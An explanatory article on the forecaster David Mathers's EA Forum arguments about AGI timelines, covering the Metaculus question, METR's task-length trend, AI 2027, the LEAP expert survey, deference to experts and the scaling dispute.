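# David Mathers's arguments on the EA Forum against short AI timelines

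## Who David Mathers is and what the dispute is about

David Mathers, a forecaster and former academic philosopher, thinks it very unlikely that anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. AGI here means AI that can do almost any human knowledge worker's job. But he thinks the chance is too large to dismiss, and he has argued at length with people who call AGI by 2030 practically impossible. He thinks the world is right to start preparing now.

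He makes these arguments on the EA Forum, the main online discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many Forum users expect AGI within a few years, so Mathers is the sceptic in most threads.

On his forum profile, Mathers describes himself as a superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments), a "former philosophy PhD", and a member since 2012 of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He names no employer there and says he is trying to get into AI governance. But in November 2025, in the comments under Yarrow Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), he wrote that he worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose work includes surveying experts and superforecasters about AI.

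He is not an AI researcher. In the same November thread he called himself a layperson who had picked up a bit of cognitive science while studying philosophy. Before about 2018, he wrote, he had never really heard of anything exciting in AI, although he followed effective altruism closely and people there already treated AI safety as a top cause. He remembers people explaining back then that programmers could not write all human knowledge into a machine by hand, and that nobody was sure neural networks, which learn from examples instead of hand-written rules, could learn a natural language. That problem now looks "somewhat solved" to him. He told Bouchard that none of this history should persuade anybody, but it does explain why he doesn't find short timelines absurd even though his own are long.

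### What the words mean

In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will cross some threshold. People with short timelines expect AGI within a few years, typically by about 2030. Forecasters often summarize their view as a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

In November 2025, Mathers put his median for AGI about 25 years away, but we can infer very little from that about how likely he thinks AGI is by 2030. Two forecasters can share a median of 2045 and still differ tenfold on the chance of AGI by 2030. For example, one might give a 10% chance by 2030 and 40% between 2030 and 2045, while the other gives 1% and 49%, with both leaving 50% for later or never.

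Transformative AI is AI that changes society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. AGI is defined by what a system can do rather than by its effects on the world, so either could in principle come without the other. Mathers relied on a similar distinction in December 2025, in the thread under Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025). After another commenter suggested that the markets were treating AGI as a real possibility, Mathers replied that new models could be "super-valuable without being able to do all human labour". For instance, they could make most white-collar workers much more productive even if the models were of little use on their own.

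Neither threshold is precise. One commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum essay, objected that people will disagree for years about whether AI "could take over from humanity", as they already have about whether AGI is here.

### Why effective altruists care about the date

People on the forum choose jobs based on how soon they expect powerful AI, since a career plan that takes fifteen years to produce results is a poor one if the AI it prepares for arrives in five. In June 2023, Mathers shared a link under the title *Interesting shallow round-up of reasons to be skeptical*. Aaron Scher, an AI safety writer, commented that some important decisions in his life depended on when powerful AI would come, and that he should probably aim at policy work if it was twenty years or more away. An older forum thread is titled *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, referring to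 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good.

The same applies to grants. In Bouchard's December 2025 thread, the commenter Mjreard estimated that the movement has only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year to use, and thought it reasonable to bet them on AI. Arepo replied that the same resources could have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations.

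During 2025, the expectation of human-level AI by about 2030 became roughly the prevailing view on the EA Forum. *The case for AGI by 2030* appeared on the forum that year. *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, described a faster scenario, in which AI agents substantially speed up AI research by the middle of 2027 and a misaligned superintelligence exists by the end of that year. This is an AI far more capable than any human, with goals its makers did not intend.

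Not everyone on the forum agreed. One commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* asked why anyone should listen to the heads of AI companies on this subject when nobody takes tobacco executives very seriously on the safety of tobacco. Mathers says he usually upvotes Bouchard's posts on AGI because they raise good, tough questions. In November 2025 he guessed, without offering a count, that plenty of forum users with short timelines had thought-through answers to those questions, and that plenty of others were "just following what they see as EA consensus".

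Some forecasts then moved later. In December 2025 Bouchard reported that the forecast for the AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had moved from 2030 to 2033 within the year. Mjreard, who defends the effective altruism movement's spending on AI, agreed that effective altruists were overestimating how close AGI was. But in May 2026 Stefan Schubert challenged the sceptics in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, which addressed the old complaint that forecasts of human-level AI rest on hunches and fragile chains of argument. He shares some of that conservatism about evidence. He thinks it might have favoured long timelines five or ten years earlier, but doubts that it still does.

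### The essay he shared in 2023

Only one of the posts listed on Mathers's profile is about the arrival of transformative AI. That post, from 28 June 2023, links to an essay by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, and the arguments in the post are theirs, not Mathers's. The essay, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), appeared in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Ramani was then a business and economics correspondent at The Economist, and Wang was a research engineer at Google DeepMind.

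Ramani and Wang define transformative AI by its observed economic impact. They start from the historical record, in which trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. "Explosive growth" would mean exceeding that rate and then continuing to accelerate. They don't rule this out, but they want strong evidence before expecting it.

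Their main argument is about bottlenecks, and they take it from the economist William Baumol, who made it in the 1960s. If an economy produces only think-pieces and buildings, and AI makes the writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the whole economy may only double in size, because people still want buildings and think-pieces can't replace them.

A figure like that could arise if each industry takes half of all working time and people want the two products in fixed proportion. A bundle that used to take one hour of work would then take 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505 hours, so output would rise by a factor of 1/0.505, or about 1.98. Even if the writing became instantaneous, the factor would only reach 2. The gain is bigger if the proportions can vary, and Ramani and Wang note that the exact number depends on how demand responds to prices and incomes.

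Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to research. If a discovery requires both summarising existing papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes, and only the summarising is automated, the pipetting still limits the speed of discovery. They quote Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation and compares invention to a class project where nobody may leave until every student has finished. This is especially relevant to short timelines because many of the fastest scenarios depend on AI automating AI research. Ramani and Wang call that "a narrow path to tread", since many of the hurdles they describe also apply to automating research.

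Some of the hurdles are technical. Robotics had lagged far behind language models, and researchers had not settled how AI could learn cause and effect or learn efficiently from little experience. High-quality training text might run out by 2026. Much human skill is also tacit, which is why a detailed recipe does not turn someone who has never cooked into a good cook.

The essay also describes social obstacles. London pays its Underground drivers close to twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace them at least partly has existed for decades. Insiders have been predicting self-driving cars since 1960, and a review the essay cites found that all 27 predictions that had come due were wrong. Regulation and physical processes slow down housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which make up over a third of US output. Ramani and Wang also argue that long-term real interest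 rates should be high if investors expect enormous wealth or catastrophe soon, but rates were low.

Parts of this have aged badly. Ramani and Wang wrote that a tenfold increase in computing power would take hundreds of billions of dollars more in hardware, and quoted an industry analyst who called this "not practical". Within a day, Scher called the cost claim plainly false. The biggest training runs at the time cost tens of millions of dollars, and a table in the essay itself listed a cost of $28 billion for a run with roughly 600 times GPT-4's estimated computing power. Wang replied that the larger figure assumed a three-month training run, and that even a hundredfold increase would still leave AI dependent on regular scientific breakthroughs. His second point is fair, but Scher was right about the price. Spending on that scale also turned out to be practical. In April 2026 Dylan Matthews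 wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that the industry was on track to invest $650–700 billion in AI infrastructure that year.

Scher's deeper objection was that the essay slides from "these hurdles might exist" to "AI must clear all of them". Wang replied that any one real hurdle can hold back growth, as the bottleneck argument implies. That reply works for growth but much less well for AGI, because the wages of Tube drivers have no bearing on whether a machine can do an accountant's job. Scher made a similar point about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery, noting that an AI could help someone commit bioterrorism without first raising GDP. So the essay makes a decent case against explosive growth and a weaker one against AGI in the sense that Mathers and his opponents mostly argue about.

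Mathers's own contribution to the post was a two-sentence introduction, in which he called the essay "pretty shallow" but said that most of its lines of thought were worth thinking through. Two days later he pasted in the full text because Ramani had asked him to. He was recommending the essay as reading, without committing himself to any of its particular arguments.

He later sounded less dismissive than Ramani and Wang on at least one point. In November 2025 he wrote to Bouchard that there were "some moderately decent reasons" to think that models good at AI research could set off a positive feedback loop. He also did not endorse Ramani and Wang's conclusion that the most pressing harms of AI are existing or near-term ones such as bias and misuse. His support for work on the larger dangers suggests that he disagreed.

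### Who he argues with

Mathers's position is clearest when he argues with Bouchard, who is much more sceptical than he is that AGI will arrive soon. Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps below 1 in 10,000. In response, Mathers mostly explains why AGI soon is possible. Despite their disagreement, Bouchard praised the "high level of reasoning transparency" in Mathers's comments in February 2026.

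Mathers disagrees with the staff of 80,000 Hours, who take AGI by 2030 seriously enough to plan around it. He thinks some of their evidence is weak. Mjreard's position is somewhere between the two. He accepts that the movement overestimates how near AGI is, but he thinks the gap between AI good enough to justify today's investment and AI that can do everything is small, which Mathers doubts.

Mathers has never set out his whole case in one essay. He makes it in replies like these to particular people, so a remark can sound like belief or disbelief depending on whom he was correcting. The date of a remark also matters, because a judgement about what AI models could do in early 2025 may not have held by the end of that year.

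Two other Davids come up in the same discussions. "David T" is a separate commenter who argued in the December 2025 thread that even a well-reasoned legal pause on AI might do serious harm. Mathers posted in that thread under his own name. David Thorstad is a critic of longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. In May 2025 Mathers asked the forum whether anyone had a convincing answer to Thorstad.

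## Whether test results and trend lines show that AGI is near

Much of the public evidence for short timelines comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. David Rein works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that models usually do very poorly on a benchmark at first, and developers then improve them until scores reach "saturation", with almost nothing left to gain. Mathers doesn't dismiss such scores, but he thinks people read too much into them because jobs involve a lot that the tests leave out.

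### The Metaculus question

In 2025, 80,000 Hours explained on the forum why it was focusing more on AGI, and cited the Metaculus AGI question as evidence that AGI could arrive by 2030. Mathers praised its staff for being willing to do something socially awkward because they thought it was right, but he objected strongly to the citation.

The question has "AGI" in its title, but forecasters on Metaculus are predicting when a system will meet its resolution criteria. For the question to resolve, an AI system has to:

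- do well enough on benchmarks of coding and general knowledge,
- put together a complicated model car, and
- imitate a human well enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person.

To get from there to AGI by 2030, you need roughly this argument:

1. Metaculus forecasters expect a system to pass these tests by about 2030.
2. They are a decent guide to when that will happen.
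3. A system that passes the tests can replace almost any knowledge worker, or is only a year or two of normal research away from doing so.

Mathers objected to the claim that passing the tests amounts to AGI, or nearly so, which he called "a highly substantive assumption". He did not dispute the forecasters' skill. None of the tests involves work carried out over days or weeks, and he thought the models of the time were worse at memory and coherence over long periods than at exam-style benchmarks. The tests also don't measure whether a model can learn a new task at anything like human speed, which seemed to him another weakness. For example, a model could meet every criterion on Metaculus without being able to work on a client's books for three weeks, as an accountant might, and pick up that client's odd filing habits from a handful of examples.

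He allowed that the assumption might be true, but it needs its own argument, and the forecast is worth much less without one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system passes the tests by 2030, and a 30% chance that such a system is AGI. That gives a 15% chance of AGI by that route. If there is also a 5% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 when no system passes the tests, the total is 17.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could give 50% on the Metaculus question and a much lower figure for AGI.

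In its reply, 80,000 Hours conceded that the Metaculus question was a mediocre proxy, for the reasons Mathers gave. It had included the question mainly to show how much its own and other people's expectations had changed in a few years. Internally, it used a Google DeepMind definition, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A footnote in its strategy document explained how the Metaculus question differed from this definition, but staff had cut the footnote from the forum version for brevity.

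Mathers found the reply reassuring. He had won the main point, but its implications are limited. The Metaculus question requires robotic skill, which desk work doesn't, so AGI in his sense could arrive before the question resolves. 80,000 Hours also thought AI might become strategically important before AGI, for instance by automating AI research, and a planner worried about that has less reason to care whether a model can do an accountant's job. No one in the thread had a clearly better forecast to show a general audience, and one person suggested a report but had not read it.

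### What he counts as real progress

In his November 2025 exchange with Bouchard, Mathers argued the other side and listed the AI achievements that had impressed him. AI systems had learned to use natural language correctly. They could play Go, which has too many possible positions for exact calculation and which people play partly by intuition. They did decently on Mathematical Olympiad problems, which he considered relatively hard to fake. Students could also use them to cheat on essays, and he thought everyone before ChatGPT would have said that writing an essay took real intelligence.

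He also described asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, earlier that year about an idea he had once seriously considered turning into a philosophy paper. Claude came up with a very clever objection that he had not thought of. He was fairly sure, though not certain, that the objection was not already in the literature.

The anecdote bears directly on the challenge in Bouchard's post to explain why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. It is weak evidence, because nobody else has assessed the objection, Mathers's knowledge of the literature may have gaps, and we don't know how many bad objections Claude would have produced on other topics. But a trained philosopher who has thought hard about an idea is a good judge of objections to it, and there was no answer key for the model to have memorised. Mathers concluded only that AI had gone from nothing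 to good philosophical arguments "at times" in about seven years.

Bouchard replied that language models were just another kind of narrow AI, like the Go program AlphaGo or the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and that Mathers should not have changed his timelines because of them. Bouchard also called it ahistorical to say that AI could do basically nothing in 2018. Mathers accepted that he had been inexact and said he was giving a layperson's impressions.

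He had a better answer on narrowness, though. He wrote that perhaps none of these systems is general, but the techniques for training them seem to be. Much the same approach to learning had worked on images, language, code, Go and proteins. AlphaFold can't write an essay, but the methods behind it and behind Claude could still be a large part of how somebody eventually builds AGI.

Bouchard returned to the subject in December with an analogy to chess. If computers could not play chess, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but IBM's Deep Blue could play it in 1996 and AGI did not follow. The analogy is a fair warning against reading too much into any single skill, but a new skill can still be some evidence. Suppose you start with a 2% chance of AGI within some period, you think AGI would have to be good with language, and you give machines a 50% chance of ever managing language.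 Once they manage it, your estimate should rise to 0.02/0.5, or 4%. If you had been 95% sure they would manage it, your estimate would rise only to about 2.1%. People who expected the success should therefore barely update, but Bouchard had told Mathers that language models came as quite a surprise. To avoid any update, Bouchard has to say that what these models do with language isn't the ability AGI needs. Bouchard does believe this, but whether it is true is what they were arguing about.

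Bouchard's stronger evidence is about learning speed. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top league after the equivalent of 60,000 years of playing against itself. Even if a human professional needs 23 years of practice, which Bouchard considers a generous assumption, the human learns more than 2,500 times faster. Mathers had raised the same weakness when he criticised the Metaculus question, but he treats it as one large gap among several, which researchers might or might not close soon. Bouchard thinks general intelligence is fast learning, and therefore that a large collection of slowly learned skills doesn't bring AGI closer.

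### Task lengths and *AI 2027*

The best-known trend line in this debate comes from METR, where Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues measured tasks by how long they take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR reported in 2025 that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months over 2024–2025.

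*AI 2027* used the trend to forecast when AI would match and then exceed the best human coders. Its forecasters started from METR's horizon at an 80% success rate, which they put at 15 minutes, and projected forward to the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. One of them set that length at about six weeks of work and another at ten years. A superhuman coder isn't the same as AGI, however. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic response from April 2025 by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the forecast with public forecasts of AGI but admitted this was "apples-to-oranges".

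The date has since moved. In December 2025 Bouchard reported that the authors were now looking at 2029, and complained that the whole forecast consisted of subjective guesses. Mathers asked what that meant, and described a hypothetical forecaster:

1. The forecaster assumes that AI is about as good at coding as humans once it can complete 90% of real-world tasks that take a human coder six months.
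2. The forecaster extends METR's trend until it reaches six-month tasks.
3. The forecaster then remembers that benchmark scores tend to overstate real-world competence, and moves the date back by a couple of doublings, or about 15 months.

The adjustment makes the forecast more subjective, but Mathers thought it was clearly an improvement. He vaguely remembered METR finding that models often failed more realistic versions of tasks they had passed, though he said he couldn't find the source.

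We can see how much judgement goes into this by putting in some numbers, which Mathers did not do. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes 12 doublings. At seven months each that is seven years, so a forecaster starting in spring 2025 would arrive at spring 2032. *AI 2027*'s forecasters assumed an initial doubling time of four and a half months, and at that constant rate the same calculation gives autumn 2029. Choosing between the two rates matters about twice as much as the 15-month correction for realism, and the data alone don't settle which is right. (Half of the *AI 2027* projections, roughly, also assumed that each doubling would be quicker than the last, which brings the date closer still.)

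METR's staff warn against reading the trend too literally. As METR (2026) explained in a January note, a time horizon of five hours means that a model has a 50% chance of completing work that would take a person five hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for that long, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The estimates are also rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about two years of progress if the time horizon doubles every seven months.

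The research group Epoch AI argued in *Where is my ten minute AGI* that the horizon can also differ by many orders of magnitude depending on the task. It pointed to a test of simple computer use on which humans typically took under two minutes and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems then managed a little over 40%. Yet the same generation of models could search, in seconds, texts that most people would need days to read. A trend line for software tasks is therefore not a forecast for bookkeeping, and Mathers's correction of a couple of doublings could be far too small for other kinds of work.

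Bouchard thought it was too small even for coding. Success on benchmarks may never turn into real-world ability, in which case no number of extra doublings would help. For example, you wouldn't expect AlphaGo to bake a croissant however good it got at Go. The comparison isn't very fair, since METR's tasks are software tasks and the forecast was about software. But it does show that a trend line can't establish whether progress on the measured tasks leads to the ability you care about.

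Mathers then clarified that he was not endorsing the particular judgements in *AI 2027*. He was also not super-confident that METR's measure was valid for real-world coding, although he probably thought it more reasonable than Bouchard did. He argued that anyone who does more than extend a trend line has to use judgement, and that Bouchard's very low probability of AGI was "made up" in the same sense. Bouchard welcomed the clarification and agreed that the low number was a subjective guess. That month, *AI 2027* also added a disclaimer that its forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

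### What the 2026 results change

Mathers's observations about what models could and couldn't do date from 2025, and his remark about long tasks quickly became dated. Early in 2026 a METR staff member, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisited predictions made on 14 January for the whole year and found that the ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative. By December models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone repeating Mathers's description of models as bad at sustained work would now have to specify the kind of work and its length. The description no longer fits programming tasks that take days, but it may still fit varied office work that takes weeks.

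Mathers's criticism of the Metaculus criteria still holds despite models' progress on long tasks, because the question still doesn't include a long task. That progress also doesn't show that models now learn unfamiliar jobs as fast as humans do. A model can finish a day's programming using what it learned in training, whereas a new employee has to learn much of the job after starting it.

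## How likely he thinks AGI is, and whose forecasts he trusts

In an exchange with Bouchard on 13 November 2025, Mathers gave numerical estimates of how likely he thinks AGI is. He objected that Bouchard's estimate of a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI by the end of 2032 was probably out of line with expert opinion.

As evidence, he cited the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and superforecasters. LEAP gave its panellists a "rapid scenario" for the end of 2030 that goes well beyond replacing people who work at desks. In that scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. AI researchers finish years of work in weeks or days, and no human freelance programmer can outperform AI. A single AI agent can write a prize-quality novel, turn it into a film and negotiate both contracts. Robots can make the local hot drink in a stranger's kitchen and fix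 the plumbing while they do the dishes.

Mathers reported that the panel's median for this scenario was 23%. He thought the true chance was considerably lower, but a lot higher than 0.1%. He had taken the survey himself as a superforecaster and couldn't remember his answer, "but maybe 2-3%?" He added that the chances were "getting rather higher by 2040". Later that day he wrote that his median for "real AGI" was probably 25 years away, or about 2050.

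Bouchard put the probability of the rapid scenario at much less than 1 in 10,000, and thought it more likely that John F. Kennedy would turn out to be alive. Mathers was also quite sceptical of the scenario, but he found this comparison incomprehensible, given that Kennedy would be 108 and a large crowd watched his assassination.

Mathers conceded that Bouchard's near-certainty would be somewhat more reasonable if the survey question required AI systems to be out in the world doing all these things by 2030 than if it only required somebody to have built models capable of them. He thought the question was about capability but was not 100% certain. Bouchard replied that requiring deployment made the scenario only modestly less likely, since nobody could develop the capabilities within five years anyway. If Mathers remembered the question correctly, his 2–3% is a forecast about what models could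 do, and his probability that robots will actually be fixing pipes all over the world by 2030 should be lower.

### How the numbers fit together

If we take 2.5% as the middle of his range, Mathers's estimate is about a ninth of the panel's and 250 times Bouchard's 1 in 10,000. In percentage points, it is much closer to Bouchard's, about 2.5 points away compared with more than 20 for the panel's. Both men's forecasts would be reason to refuse an even-money bet on the rapid scenario, but a government deciding whether to spend money on precautions would care a great deal about the factor of 250 between them.

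Mathers's figures of 2.5% by 2030 and 50% by 2050 imply that the yearly chance of AGI rises over time. If the yearly chance were constant and the total reached 50% after 25 years, the chance within *t* years would be 1 − 2^(−*t*/25), or about 13% within five years and 24% within ten. A yearly chance of 0.5% until the end of 2030 and 3.3% after that, for example, would fit his figures and give about 30% by 2040. Mathers never gave yearly chances like these, but his remark about 2040 suggests a similar pattern.

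The rapid scenario and AGI are different events, so the comparison isn't exact. AGI in the desk-work sense doesn't require robots that can do plumbing, so he could consistently give it more than a 2–3% chance by 2030. But he seems to have meant something demanding by "real AGI". He said even the rapid scenario might not qualify, because AI might still be unable to replace manual labour.

In January 2026 Mathers commented on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), in which the philosopher Richard Chappell argued that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. Mathers thought the chance within a decade was over 1%, but he didn't know how to prove it to a sceptic. He couldn't point to evidence that AGI was fewer than 20 jumps away, if each was the size of the recent ones. He also strongly agreed that there probably wouldn't be AGI within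 ten years.

In that thread, Mathers used a calculation to show how little you have to assume before the risk from AGI deserves attention. Suppose there is a 25% chance of AGI in the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade. Cutting the coming decade's share by a factor of five still leaves 0.5%, which he thought worth worrying about. The 25% was not his own forecast, since his median of 2050 implies a 50% chance by then.

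On 26 January, Bouchard asked Mathers for a median year or a probability by some date, and how much a collapse in AI valuations would change that forecast. The November numbers are more specific than anything Mathers wrote in the January thread. The recent comments on his profile, mostly about philosophy, contain no new date. Bouchard had meanwhile become more confident, and by late November 2025 put the probability of AGI before the end of 2034 at significantly less than 1 in 5,000.

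Waiting until 2031 won't do much to settle who was right unless the rapid scenario arrives. Bouchard gave a 99.99% chance that it won't and Mathers gave about 97.5%, a ratio of 1.03, so its failure to arrive would barely favour Bouchard. Its arrival would favour Mathers by at least 250 to 1. Bouchard said in November that the scenario's failure to arrive would settle little, and wanted to talk about how AI works instead of comparing probabilities.

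### What the panel's 23% measures

Mathers disclosed in the same comment that the survey he cited was his employer's. He had some reason to want readers to think well of it, but he was hardly promoting its result, since his own answer was much lower.

Mathers told Bouchard to take the survey seriously even before seeing it. He argued that being told of a 23% median was already evidence that Bouchard's estimate was several orders of magnitude below the experts', unless Bouchard was very confident that Mathers was lying or mistaken, or that the institute had assembled its panel incompetently. Bouchard refused to update on a document nobody had shown him, but he found the report soon afterwards and came back with objections.

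The most serious one is about the wording. LEAP had asked, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what had happened, so panellists were forecasting other people's votes. One panellist might answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid". Another might be sure that 23% will choose it, because some people are always more impressed than others, and yet think the scenario itself almost impossible. If 23% is the share a panellist expects on average, the chance that at least half the panel chooses "rapid" could be anything from 0 to 46%.

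The words "best matching" loosen it further. If progress by 2030 falls between the moderate and rapid descriptions but slightly nearer to rapid, a careful panellist should choose "rapid" even though half the description is false. Mathers's phrase "a 23% chance" was therefore a looser summary than he seems to have realised. But 1 in 10,000 is still very hard to reconcile with the answer. The median panellist expects nearly a quarter of colleagues to choose "rapid", so the panel doesn't regard rapid progress as absurd.

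Bouchard also complained that panellists could not reject all three scenarios, and summed up the options as "AGI, AGI, and AGI". This is overstated. In the slow scenario, AI can handle roughly half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, write full-length novels and largely substitute for a competent assistant. That is a lot, but it falls short of AGI, and at least the software part was a sensible floor given the programming that models could do by December 2026. A panellist who expected less than the slow scenario could still choose "slow" without adding to the 23%. At most, the three descriptions may have made rapid progress seem more normal.

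According to Bouchard, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, which the institute reduced to 12% of the total by weighting, and only about 45% of the experts had technical expertise in AI. Bouchard worried about information cascades, in which people who have already influenced each other's forecasts are counted as independent evidence. The worry is reasonable, but respondents with 12% of the weight have a limited direct effect on the median. Even if all of them gave higher answers than everyone else, removing them would move the median only to the original 44th percentile. Their influence on the other panellists is harder to measure.

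Older surveys also suggest that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the thread under *The case for AGI by 2030*, a sceptical commenter cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. Someone pointed out in reply that the same survey found a 25% chance that AI could do all tasks better than a human by 2032. The commenter also cited a median superforecaster estimate of 2081 for AGI, made in 2022, before ChatGPT. Mathers's median is about 30 years earlier, so his forecast is not especially late for a superforecaster.

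### How far to move towards people who disagree

In the comments on Chappell's post, an AI researcher writing as fergusq rejected deferring to smart people and wanted to judge their arguments instead. Mathers called this a mistake if your goal is accurate probabilities. He argued that since you know you can misjudge an argument, you should keep some probability that credible people are right and you have misjudged their arguments. You can still question an expert, and even disagree overall, while moving your estimate partway toward theirs. Mathers was much more confident of this general rule than of any particular probability of superintelligence.

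The rule makes extreme forecasts difficult to justify, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose your own reading of the evidence gives the rapid scenario a 0.01% chance, but you think there is a 10% chance that you are wrong and the panel's 23% is right. Your overall estimate is then 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 2.3%. To stay below 0.1%, you would have to give the panel less than a 0.4% chance of being right.

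If Mathers averages probabilities in the same way and ends up at 2.5%, he can be giving the panel at most about 11% of the weight, even if he sees no chance of the scenario on his own reading of the evidence. He then needs a reason to discount the experts so heavily after telling Bouchard to listen to them.

Mathers never gave a full answer. His position is consistent, because he only ever asked for some movement, and the result depends on how the estimates are combined. If you average the logarithms of the odds, someone with a private estimate of 0.2% who gives the panel's 23% equal weight ends up at about 2.4%. Panellists also have reason to report what they think independently, because, as Bouchard pointed out in January, forecasters who all adopt the group's average throw away the information that made it worth having. But if Mathers was reporting independently, the 2–3% was his private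 estimate, and his view after deferring ought to be higher. The odd wording of LEAP's question is a better reason to discount the 23% than any he offered.

Bouchard also replied that not every group with a shared opinion deserves deference. He counted climate scientists as an expert community, but not people who have spent years studying UFOs. He said that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and asked whether Mathers gave Hindu metaphysics more than a 1% chance of being true. Mathers answered that supernatural beliefs conflict with a basic scientific picture of the world and AGI doesn't. He thought there was enough real expertise behind the shorter forecasts to give them some weight, but admitted that this was not completely obvious.

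Mathers named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He also pointed out that Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, whom people often quote as sceptics, seemed to consider about 10 years and 10–20 years reasonable guesses, respectively. Both guesses are earlier than Mathers's own median. Fergusq was unimpressed, because Bengio, Hinton and others had relied mainly on benchmarks in a report and admitted there that AI systems did worse on realistic workplace tasks. Mathers replied that slower progress on those tasks still counts as progress.

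If it is right to defer partly to experts, it is also right to update when they change their minds. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, after a period of doubt about short timelines in 2025, many experts suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. By Mathers's rule, this is a reason to raise his 2025 estimates somewhat, unless the new forecasts rest on evidence he has already counted.

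### The dispute over scaling

Bouchard's confidence rested partly on a calculation by Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord estimated that using reinforcement learning to get another improvement as large as the step between successive GPT models would take 1,000,000 times the total training compute. xAI had trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips in one data centre, so this would require a million data centres of the same size and five years' worth of the world's electricity.

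Bouchard was almost certain that nobody would do this by the end of 2030, which is hard to dispute if Ord's arithmetic is right. Bouchard also argued that because this was physically impossible, the probability of the rapid scenario was below 1 in 10,000. That conclusion also assumes that nobody can reach the scenario without at least one more such gain from this kind of reinforcement learning.

Mathers objected that Bouchard's argument was missing a premise. Nobody had calculated how much compute AGI needs, as Bouchard had admitted, and nobody could know what techniques would be available by 2029. Mathers cited Epoch AI's view that quite a lot of recent progress had come from better algorithms rather than scaling. Companies could evidently still scale to some degree, since they were spending enormous sums on data centres, and he expected them to reach financial limits before physical ones.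 He was "pretty dubious" that current techniques would reach AGI with any realistic amount of scaling, but he complained that Bouchard wrote as though somebody had proved they couldn't.

He was right about the logic, but better algorithms are a weaker answer to Ord than they seem. To make up a factor of a million in five years, algorithms would have to become about 16 times more efficient every year. Mathers's reply is stronger if progress comes by some other route. Bouchard had doubts about the other routes too. He cited Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had said that the older method of training on huge amounts of text had reached a plateau. He also noted that letting a model compute for longer on each question costs money every time somebody asks one.

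Bouchard also made an argument that doesn't depend on electricity, which is that the rapid scenario requires AI that generalises far better, learns from far less data, learns effectively from video and keeps learning after training. Bouchard thinks more compute won't solve any of these problems, so somebody has to make new discoveries. But Bouchard wrote of the video problem, in a footnote to the post, that "we have no idea when it will be solved". That is hard to reconcile with being 99.99% sure that the whole set of discoveries won't come within five years.

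The two positions can be reconciled if the problems are separate. If each of the four has a 10% chance of being solved by 2030, and the chances are independent, the chance of solving all four is 1 in 10,000. But a method that let AI learn quickly from little data might help with all of them. If the first solution has a 10% chance and each of the others then has a 50% chance, the chance of solving all four is 1.25%, or about half of Mathers's figure. (Neither of them offered the 10% and 50% figures.) Much of their disagreement could therefore be about whether AI is missing one big idea or several unrelated ones.

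### What laboratory leaders' predictions are worth

Mathers gives the AI companies' own predictions "some weight", though he expects the companies to lie to some degree in their own interests and to sincerely overestimate how fast they will progress. In a comment on Chappell's post, he gave three reasons for listening to them anyway: they are at the cutting edge of the science, they have some incentive not to overpromise so badly that nobody believes them again, and outsiders keep giving them large sums of money.

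Fergusq thought Mathers was underestimating the incentive to lie. OpenAI could go bankrupt if it failed to deliver, Fergusq argued, so its chief executive would say AGI was close whatever he believed. Mathers answered that hype only pays if serious investors believe it, and he doubted many would put money into a 1-in-1,000 chance of a big pay-off. In Fergusq's experience, investors often don't understand what they are buying. He mentioned a person whose company sold for millions because its idea sounded good, though it had no product, clients or research.

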